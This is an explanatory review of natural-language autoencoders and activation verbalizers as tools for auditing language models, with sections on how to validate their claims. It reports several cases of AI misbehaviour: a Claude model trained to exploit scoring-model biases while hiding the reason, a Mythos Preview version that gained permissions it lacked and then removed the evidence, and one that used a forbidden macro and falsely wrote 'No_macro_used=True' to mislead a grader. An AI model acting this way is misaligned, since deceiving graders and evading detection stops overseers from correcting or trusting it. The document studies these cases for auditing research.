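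When given the activations for the text of a problem, an activation oracle for Qwen3-8B wrote convincing solutions that led to the right answer. It did so about as often when Qwen got the problem badly wrong, and in those cases the oracle was probably solving the problem itself.

Descriptions of mistakes matter most to auditors, but these were the least informative. Gemma gave 763 wrong answers across the full set, and only two descriptions identified a mistake that convincingly explained the answer. One of the two mentioned Carmichael numbers, and Claude could easily guess that mistake without seeing the description. Small open models may do little hidden reasoning on such problems, in which case even a perfect verbalizer would have little to describe.

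### Does the model suspect a test?

A model's hidden suspicion that it is being tested is harder to verify, because researchers cannot observe it or check it by rerunning an edited prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead changed conditions that should make Claude Opus 4.6 more or less suspicious, then looked for matching changes in the descriptions.

For each conversation, the researchers ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from Claude's responses. A grading model checked the descriptions for signs that Claude recognized it was being tested, and a single sign was enough to flag the whole conversation. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97 per cent of them.

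| Change in conditions | Expected effect on flagged conversations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and ability tests instead of real use | More | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, compared with 4% for internal coding conversations |
| Adding or subtracting a direction for "being tested" | More when added, fewer when subtracted | As expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to look realistic | Fewer | Equal or fewer on all 11 tests, though several differences were within the noise |

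On seven of the ten tests above 5 per cent, Claude never wrote that it might be in a test. These results are the main evidence for the claim that NLAs can detect unspoken suspicion.

The 5 per cent threshold is weakly supported, however, because the rate for real use comes from only 2 flagged conversations out of 50. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 14 per cent, so a test with a rate just above 5 per cent may be no different from real use. Both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations, though, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower than 4 per cent.

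The percentages also depend heavily on the rule that one sign is enough to flag a conversation. If the NLA produced a false sign in one description out of 1,000, about 5 per cent of conversations would still be flagged (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). Sampling more tokens would raise the figure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore warn that a score of 20 per cent doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20 per cent of the time. They recommend using the scores only to compare tests or conditions. On the blackmail test, the NLA's descriptions led to fewer flagged conversations than Claude's own written statements did.

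Šekrst and Geld object that the three comparisons do not show that the model believes it is being tested. Tests differ from real use in many ways. For example, their scenarios are artificial, and benchmark questions have a standard format. An activation that represented any of these features would change in the same direction as one that represented a suspicion of being tested.

Some of the descriptions counted as signs of awareness fit this objection. One was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which refers to a set of difficult science questions used to test models. A model could recognize that style of question without concluding that it was being tested.

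The steering experiment answers part of the objection. It left the prompts unchanged, so their format cannot explain the result. But the researchers built the steering direction by comparing a prompt that said the model was being tested with one that did not. The direction may carry the topic of testing, and the verbalizer's output could mention that topic whether or not Claude believed it was being tested. Real conversations that resemble tests are a more useful comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included real traffic flagged for harmful requests, and the NLA identified little of it as a test. Harmful content is therefore an unlikely explanation, but benchmark formatting remains a possible one.

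A simpler method would be to ask Claude afterwards whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because asking could prompt Claude to put together clues it had not combined before, and because a deceptive model might lie. They think a verbalizer is less likely to combine clues because it receives only one activation, but they call this speculation.

### Case studies from Claude audits

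In its audits, Anthropic has used other methods to check what the descriptions suggested. The clearest success was with the early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation it replied in Russian, and the descriptions referred to a Russian-speaking user before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

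The references were so early and persistent that the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They thought some prompts might have been translated into English while their responses were left in the original language, and they later found such data. This finding supports their account of how the behaviour arose, but gives less support to the claim that Claude represented the user as a native Russian speaker, since a model trained on such data might prepare a Russian reply without representing anything about the user.

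In the rigged calculator case, the attribution graph similarly confirmed that Claude had worked out 491 before the tool returned 492. But the descriptions also mentioned deception when Claude gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that Claude had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive, because no earlier description mentioned deception. The part of the graph they report concerns the two numbers and tests neither reading, so the claim of most interest to a safety auditor, that Claude had not planned to deceive, had no independent check.

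In a third case, Opus 4.6 kept giving a wrong answer, such as 48, to a mathematics problem, although its written reasoning repeatedly reached 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorized the problem with a wrong answer. The NLA's descriptions supported this hypothesis and helped them trace the behaviour to the training data.

Karvonen and colleagues question whether the NLA was needed to find any of these hypotheses. They wrote short accounts of four behaviours from the NLA paper (the three above and the rhyming couplet) without giving the causes. Ten times for each behaviour, they asked two Claude models whose training predated the paper for their five best guesses at the cause. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of the 10 attempts for every behaviour and both models.

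The people who wrote these accounts knew the causes, so their choice of details may have made the guesses easier. The descriptions may also have helped auditors choose which guess to investigate, which a list of guesses doesn't do. But the result still weakens the case studies as evidence of discovery. If Claude can guess the cause from the behaviour, a verbalizer trained from Claude might sometimes do the same from traces of the behaviour in an activation.

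### An audit with a planted objective

When researchers train a model to have a particular objective, they can compare an audit's findings with a known answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scored its answers. Anthropic first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all such scoring models. These ranged from giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate to giving lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained it to act on 47 of the biases while concealing the reason.

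An auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, questioned this model and investigated it with various tools. The agent succeeded if its report established that the model knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon; a report that only listed odd habits did not count. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and found descriptions that linked the chocolate to known biases in scoring models.

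According to published summaries of Anthropic's work, agents without access to the training data succeeded in 12 to 15 per cent of audits with NLAs and in less than 3 per cent with other interpretability tools. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found. When agents could search the documents from the first training stage, a simple search found the fictional study almost at once, and the NLA did not help.

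Two features of the design affect how much this proves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed an earlier grading rule to give agents credit for evidence from the model's internal states. This is reasonable, but it favours tools that can put such evidence into words. The researchers also trained the NLA from a copy of the altered Haiku, so the verbalizer had learned about the fictional study too. It could have mentioned the study from its own training after detecting only a recipe with chocolate.

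This might not matter to an auditor, since a fact stored in a copy of the model is also stored in the model. But the descriptions would not show what the model was representing when it wrote the recipe. Researchers could check by running the same verbalizer on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5. If the descriptions still mentioned the biases, the information would be coming from the verbalizer.

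### How audit reports use the descriptions

Anthropic publishes its audit results in system cards, which are reports on how it tested each model. Bazzani and Mossing summarize two uses of NLAs from these reports. In the first, NLA descriptions of Claude Opus 4.8 while it was still in training suggested that it sometimes had a grader in mind, even though grading came up in neither the prompt nor its output. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain permissions it did not have, then removed the evidence. According to the NLA descriptions, the removal was an attempt to avoid detection.

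In the second case, the actions are on record and only the motive depends on the descriptions. The same is true of another Mythos Preview example that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its work. The line is plainly false, but only the descriptions indicate that the model meant it to mislead a grader. That is a plausible reading of the false line, so a verbalizer could have reached it by inference.

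Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has separate sections on measuring the model's unspoken awareness of being tested and on inhibiting its internal representations of that awareness. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, verbalizers may confabulate, but consistent mentions of a concept at several positions are solid evidence. The evidence is less than solid if the mentions come only from neighbouring tokens, because their activations have much in common.

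Some figures in later cards are also hard to interpret without knowing the method. Digital Applied (2026), citing the Claude Mythos 5 card, reports that interpretability tools found hidden awareness of grading in about 24 per cent of training episodes in certain coding environments, and active exploitation in 6 per cent. Like figures for awareness of tests, these percentages can depend on how many positions researchers examine and how they combine the results. Karvonen and colleagues note that statements in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 cards about how far to trust interpretability findings are mostly hedged.

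Anthropic's public announcement of NLAs, titled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", was less cautious. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators who read such claims will treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of a suspicious description as proof of innocence.

### Finding hypotheses and confirming them

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using descriptions to generate hypotheses and then testing them by other means. A description can be useful for this even if most of its details are false. In the language-switching case, one correct theme was enough to lead the researchers to the right part of the training data, and a wrong lead would only have wasted some of their time.

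Descriptions may be most useful for flagging conversations that nobody would otherwise examine, which Karvonen and colleagues accept as a real use. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractically expensive to describe every token of a conversation longer than about ten thousand tokens. An auditor therefore has to choose which tokens to describe, and may miss a sign that appears at only a few positions.

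A description needs much more support before auditors can use it as evidence. Šekrst and Geld point out that the advice to confirm findings by other means works best in cases where auditors have little need for NLAs. Auditors can check an explanation of a language switch against the training data, but they have no comparable record of whether a model suspected it was being tested or had a hidden aim. Karvonen and colleagues propose testing tools on similar questions with known answers, because good results could justify more trust in the tools where the answers are unknown. On their own set of such questions, using NLAs worked no better than reading the conversation.

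## How to evaluate a round-trip check

Auditors who use a round-trip check to judge single claims need to know its hit rate (the share of true claims that pass) and its false-pass rate (the share of false claims that pass). FVE measures neither rate. For example, a claim might pass if altering it lowers the reconstruction score by more than a set threshold.

### What a pass is worth

In this illustrative example, an auditor checks 1,000 specific claims, of which 24 per cent are true, the same share as for the details in the Opus 4.6 descriptions. The hit rate is 28 per cent, which is how often the score in Dingeto's control picked out a topic known to be in the activation. The false-pass rate of 5 per cent is an assumption.

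| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 67 | 173 | 240 |
| False claims | 38 | 722 | 760 |
| All claims | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

A claim that passes the check has about a 64 per cent chance of being true (67/105), up from 24 per cent before the check. A claim that fails still has about a 19 per cent chance (173/895). Passing claims are therefore worth following up, although more than a third of them are false. Deleting every failed claim would remove 173 of the 240 true ones.

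The chance that a passing claim is true depends heavily on the false-pass rate, because false claims are so common. If 10 per cent of false claims passed, that chance would be 47 per cent, and if only 1 per cent passed, it would be 90 per cent. It also depends on how many claims were true to begin with. For Opus 4.6, 64 per cent of claims about themes were true. With the same hit and false-pass rates, a theme claim that passed would have a 91 per cent chance of being true, and even one that failed would more likely be true than false.

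An average reconstruction score can't replace these rates. The two NLAs that the MATS researchers trained had nearly equal FVEs, but 7.6 per cent of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with only 0.7 per cent of the second one's. If the hit and false-pass rates assumed above applied to both NLAs, a claim that passed the check would have about a 32 per cent chance of being true if it came from the first and 4 per cent if it came from the second.

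### Decide what kind of claim to test

The first step in evaluating a round-trip check is to identify the level of the claim, which determines whether the right answer comes from the passage, from something researchers put into the activation, or from an experiment on the target's behaviour. Error rates measured at one level may not hold at another, so a check that works well on names in the passage may be useless for claims about motives.

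### Compare the score with a floor

A score means little until researchers know what an irrelevant description would have scored. The floor here is the average score of descriptions paired with the wrong activations, and the normalised score applies the same correction as in the comparison of explainers:

(score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The correction can change the conclusion. One of Denamganaï's tests measured how often a reconstructor, given the NLA's description of Qwen2.5-7B's activation, ranked a reworded true account of a conversation above a false one. The reconstructor from Gemma's NLA did so 72.1 per cent of the time, the best result of any method that didn't use the conversation itself. But it also did so 69.9 per cent of the time when given the description of a different conversation. The normalised score is (0.721 − 0.699) / (1 − 0.699), or about 7 per cent, which was not significantly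 different from zero. The reconstructor could apparently distinguish the reworded account from the false ones whatever the description contained.

Researchers have to choose baseline activations carefully. The LessWrong post *Exploring generalization in NLAs* compares reconstructions with both a random baseline and a shuffled one. It notes that any model that has learned the rough shape of a layer's activations will beat the random baseline, but beating the shuffled one takes information about the particular text. Shuffled pairs can still share information, however. Dingeto first built a control for a probe by pairing each item with the next one in the dataset. The control scored 0.163, which was above chance, because neighbouring items often came from the same document and shared the same facts. Pairing items half the dataset apart brought the control back to chance.

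A floor that is harder to beat uses text that is relevant but of no interest to an auditor. Bazzani and Mossing's reconstructor for Qwen3-8B received only the last 12 tokens of the passage and reached an FVE of 0.64. They compared it with an NLA whose verbalizer received the activations at 12 consecutive positions, which reached about 0.8. With 0.64 as the floor, the normalised score is (0.8 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64), or 0.44, so this NLA closed less than half of the gap between a short quotation and perfect reconstruction. Even that score may overstate the quality of its descriptions, because they contained on average a run of 11.2 tokens copied from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA.

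This comparison is fair only if the reconstructor has been trained on the baseline text. Dingeto fed raw passages to the public reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B, and they scored 0.27, compared with 0.84 for the NLA's descriptions. Dingeto attributes only a small part of the difference to the reconstructor's training on descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing's result makes that doubtful, because their reconstructor did far better with only 12 tokens once it had been trained on such input. But the two experiments used different models and scores, so their results don't show how much of Dingeto's gap would remain if the reconstructor were trained on raw passages.

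### Change one claim and nothing else

The next step is to alter a single claim and rescore the description. Bad edits can easily spoil the result. A model that Dingeto rejected as an editor changed only the intended claim in 68.4 per cent of its edits. Dingeto had already used this model's labels in another experiment, and withdrew several of that experiment's results after finding that about a third of the labels were contaminated.

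Replacing the words of the claim with neutral filler takes less compute because it requires no editing model. The results agreed almost perfectly with those of the valid edits (AUC 0.997). Researchers should also make edits that leave every claim intact, to see how much the score changes by chance, and set the threshold above that amount. If a description repeats a claim, they need to change every mention of it.

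Evaluators must also confirm that the altered claim is false, which is difficult. Denamganaï first asked a judging model whether the conversation supported each altered account. The judge rejected true accounts when its instructions were strict and accepted plainly false ones when they were loose. For example, it accepted a "time-traveling" adventure in place of a "reality-shifting" one. Denamganaï then asked the judge to choose between two accounts. When both were true, it chose the same one in both orders only 28 per cent of the time, and it tended to choose whichever came first. Denamganaï therefore kept a false account only if the judge chose the true one over it in both orders and the new words did not occur in the conversation.

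### Plant claims with known answers

Researchers can measure the hit rate and the false-pass rate by inserting claims they know to be true or false. The true and false claims should contain the same mix of themes and details. Researchers should choose the threshold using one group of claims and count passes in a separate group. Denamganaï's rankings compare claims only within a conversation, which amounts to allowing a different threshold for each conversation. An auditor would normally need one threshold for all conversations, a harder test that Denamganaï leaves to future work.

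The number of planted claims also matters. If 5 of 100 false claims pass, the true false-pass rate could plausibly be about 2 to 11 per cent. In the worked example, the probability that a passing claim is true would then be between 44 and 80 per cent. With 1,000 false claims and 50 passes, that probability narrows to between about 58 and 70 per cent.

Planting is most difficult for claims about what the target's processing does, but Denamganaï managed it for one such claim. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B answered multiple-choice questions without writing out their reasoning. If a model answers B on its own but switches to D when the prompt mentions that a professor favours D, the claim that the hint caused the answer is true. As a control, Denamganaï made the hint favour B, the answer the model gave anyway, so the claim was false. The two prompts look alike, so the cases can be distinguished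 only by running the model without a hint.

The design still left a shortcut, because hints that caused a switch always pointed to a wrong answer, while control hints usually pointed to the right one. On one of the question sets, someone who knew the correct answers but nothing about the model could separate the two cases with an AUC of 0.82. Denamganaï therefore repeated the scoring on questions where every hint pointed to a wrong answer.

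Denamganaï then tested the true and false claims in several ways. In some tests, a judging model compared the claims with the NLA's description. In others, the reconstructor turned each claim into an activation, which Denamganaï compared with the real one. None of these methods closed more than 8 per cent of the gap between its floor and a perfect score, for either model. None of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint. Yet a simple probe could predict from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.73 for Qwen and 0.76 and 0.87 for Gemma on the two sets of questions.

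Bazzani and Mossing suggested that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done without a hint. Denamganaï's probe results count against that explanation, at least for this task, because the activations held a usable signal that the descriptions left out. An evaluation with planted claims should therefore include a probe. Without one, a low hit rate could mean either that the check is poor or that the activations contained no signal to find.

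### Repeat with an independent reconstructor

A false claim can pass a round-trip check because the verbalizer and its reconstructor share a private code. Researchers can test for this, as Dingeto did, by rescoring the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor. If the false claims then fail while planted true claims still pass, a shared code is a more likely explanation than a poor second reconstructor.

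Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, avoid using a trained reconstructor. Their method, Concept Lens, puts a short phrase such as "black hole" into a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence about the capital of France. They average the target's activations over that sentence and subtract the activations the sentence produces by itself. They use the result as the vector for "black hole" and compare it with the activation under study. This vector is produced without a verbalizer, so it can't depend on a private code.

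Gong and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 sentences that require a concept without naming it. For example, one describes the event horizon as the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, without naming the black hole. When they added the right concept to the list of candidates, it ranked in the top ten for 80 to 99 per cent of the sentences, depending on the model and the version of the method. When the method had to suggest the candidates itself, the figure fell to between 23 and 62 per cent. Adding the right concept therefore showed that most failures came from the method not suggesting it, and that the scoring worked well once it was on the list.

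These figures use a looser criterion than a hit rate for single claims, because a concept counted if it reached the top ten at any of several layers. The method also works on short phrases, while a typical NLA claim is a whole statement. It may be able to confirm that an activation involves a black hole, but not what the target model inferred about it.

### Put the rebuilt activation back

The distance between the original and rebuilt activations is an imperfect guide to whether the rebuilt one preserves what the target model uses. A small error may remove important information and do more damage than a large but harmless one. Researchers can measure the damage by replacing the original activation with the rebuilt one and checking how much the target model's predictions worsen.

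EleutherAI, a research group, tried an early version of this with labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's encoder normally computes which features are active and how strongly. EleutherAI instead used a language model to predict this from the labels, then put the resulting activations into layer 11 of the open model Gemma 2 9B. In preliminary tests, replacing the encoder completely almost destroyed Gemma's performance.

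When EleutherAI tested the parts of the task separately, the language model recognized fewer than half of the active features and correctly dismissed about 90 per cent of the inactive ones. Only about 50 of the autoencoder's 131,000 features are active at a time, so a 10 per cent error rate wrongly switches on about 13,000. EleutherAI estimated that the model would have to dismiss at least 99.9 per cent of inactive features correctly to produce coherent text. The labels' existing quality scores predicted how often the model classified a feature correctly, but even labels that scored well were far from good enough to run Gemma.

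A common way to express the damage appears in *SharedSAE* (2026), a paper on autoencoders that serve several language models at once. It uses the target's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token:

share recovered = (loss with average activation − loss with rebuilt activation) / (loss with average activation − normal loss)

Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally, 6.0 with the average activation, and 2.2 with the rebuilt activation. The share recovered is 3.8/4.0, or 95 per cent. Despite this high share, the loss of ability is noticeable, because an increase of 0.2 means that the target typically gives the correct next token 18 per cent less probability. The paper therefore also reports how much the target's whole set of next-token probabilities changes (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

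A description can be incomplete even if the rebuilt activation barely changes the model's predictions. In EleutherAI's tests, keeping only the strongest 20 per cent of the active features brought the divergence in predictions to roughly the level of the full autoencoder. Ordinary predictions thus depend mostly on the strongest features, and a faint suspicion of being tested could be missing from the rebuilt activation without affecting them much.

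The same procedure can help explain edits that have no effect. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6's activation with one rebuilt from the "mouse" description, the model's rhyme did not change. Researchers could run the model twice more, once with the activation rebuilt from the unedited description and once with the average activation. If the model still rhymes on "rabbit" with the average activation, the plan must also be available elsewhere, perhaps at other tokens. If it loses the rhyme in both runs, the reconstruction probably lost the plan. Researchers have to rescale any rebuilt activation to the length of the original, because NLA training ignores an activation's length and so does not score the description on it.

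### Repeat the test as the models change

Hit and false-pass rates apply only to the version of an NLA that was tested. Some of Bazzani and Mossing's scores fell during later training while reconstruction kept improving. On the model that Anthropic trained to exploit its scorer, the NLA generally mentioned the scorer's biases more often as training went on, but the mentions spiked about halfway through, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not know why. Testing only at that point would have made the finished NLA look better than it was.

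The target may change as well. Dingeto trained probes on small target models and then continued training the targets. Within 1,500 steps, the probes' accuracy fell almost to chance. A simple linear translation between the old and new activations, fitted on about 7,000 pairs, fully restored their accuracy, so the information was still there. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have seen NLAs work well on other fine-tuned versions of the same target but did not study this carefully. Until someone does, it is safest to rerun the planted-claim test after every substantial change to either model, with new claims each time if training has rewarded accuracy on the old ones.

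### Training the target to be easier to check

All these steps measure a check without improving it. Dingeto's proposed repair leaves the verbalizer alone and changes the target, so that a probe can verify chosen facts directly. During training, small linear predictors try to read those facts from the target's activations, and the target learns to keep them readable:

total loss = next-token loss + w × the predictors' loss

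The weight w sets how much readability counts. Dingeto calls the method RECAP and tested it on Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters. The chosen facts were whether each of 64 common words had occurred in the last 64 tokens. Dingeto discarded the predictors and trained new probes to check that the facts had become readable.

The new probe ranked a verbalizer's true claims above its false ones with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 on a target trained without RECAP. It flagged 93 per cent of the false claims, and 87 per cent of its flags were correct. The descriptions improved less. The share of true claims rose from 6 to 44 per cent, so a reader would still have needed the probe to identify the false ones.

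The probe also has the advantage of reading the activation rather than the text. Text optimised for the reconstruction score can contain falsehoods that the round-trip check misses, and adjusting the check's threshold cannot fix this.

For 64 words, the repair raised the next-token loss by about 0.01, too little to distinguish from zero. For 512 words, the loss rose by 0.14 to 0.20, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 13 to 18 per cent. When Dingeto then fine-tuned the model without the predictors, most of the added readability disappeared within 250 steps, but applying them at every tenth step preserved much of it.

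The choice of facts is a more serious limitation. For words just outside the chosen 64, the probe did no better than on an ordinary target (AUCs of 0.66 and 0.70). The predictors also need correct answers to learn from. These are easy to get for recent words, which an auditor could check in the text anyway, but nobody has them for a hidden motive or a suspicion of being tested. A fact that can be read from an activation may also have no effect on what the model does. In Dingeto's tests, intervening on the activation barely changed the model's behaviour.

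A developer also can't apply the repair to a finished model without further training, and an audit of the altered model applies to the released model only if the developer releases the altered version. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a short list of facts that the developer can label and knows in advance will matter, such as whether a user has mentioned being a child. Dingeto has not tested the method on large models, where a loss of even one per cent in prediction could be a serious drawback.
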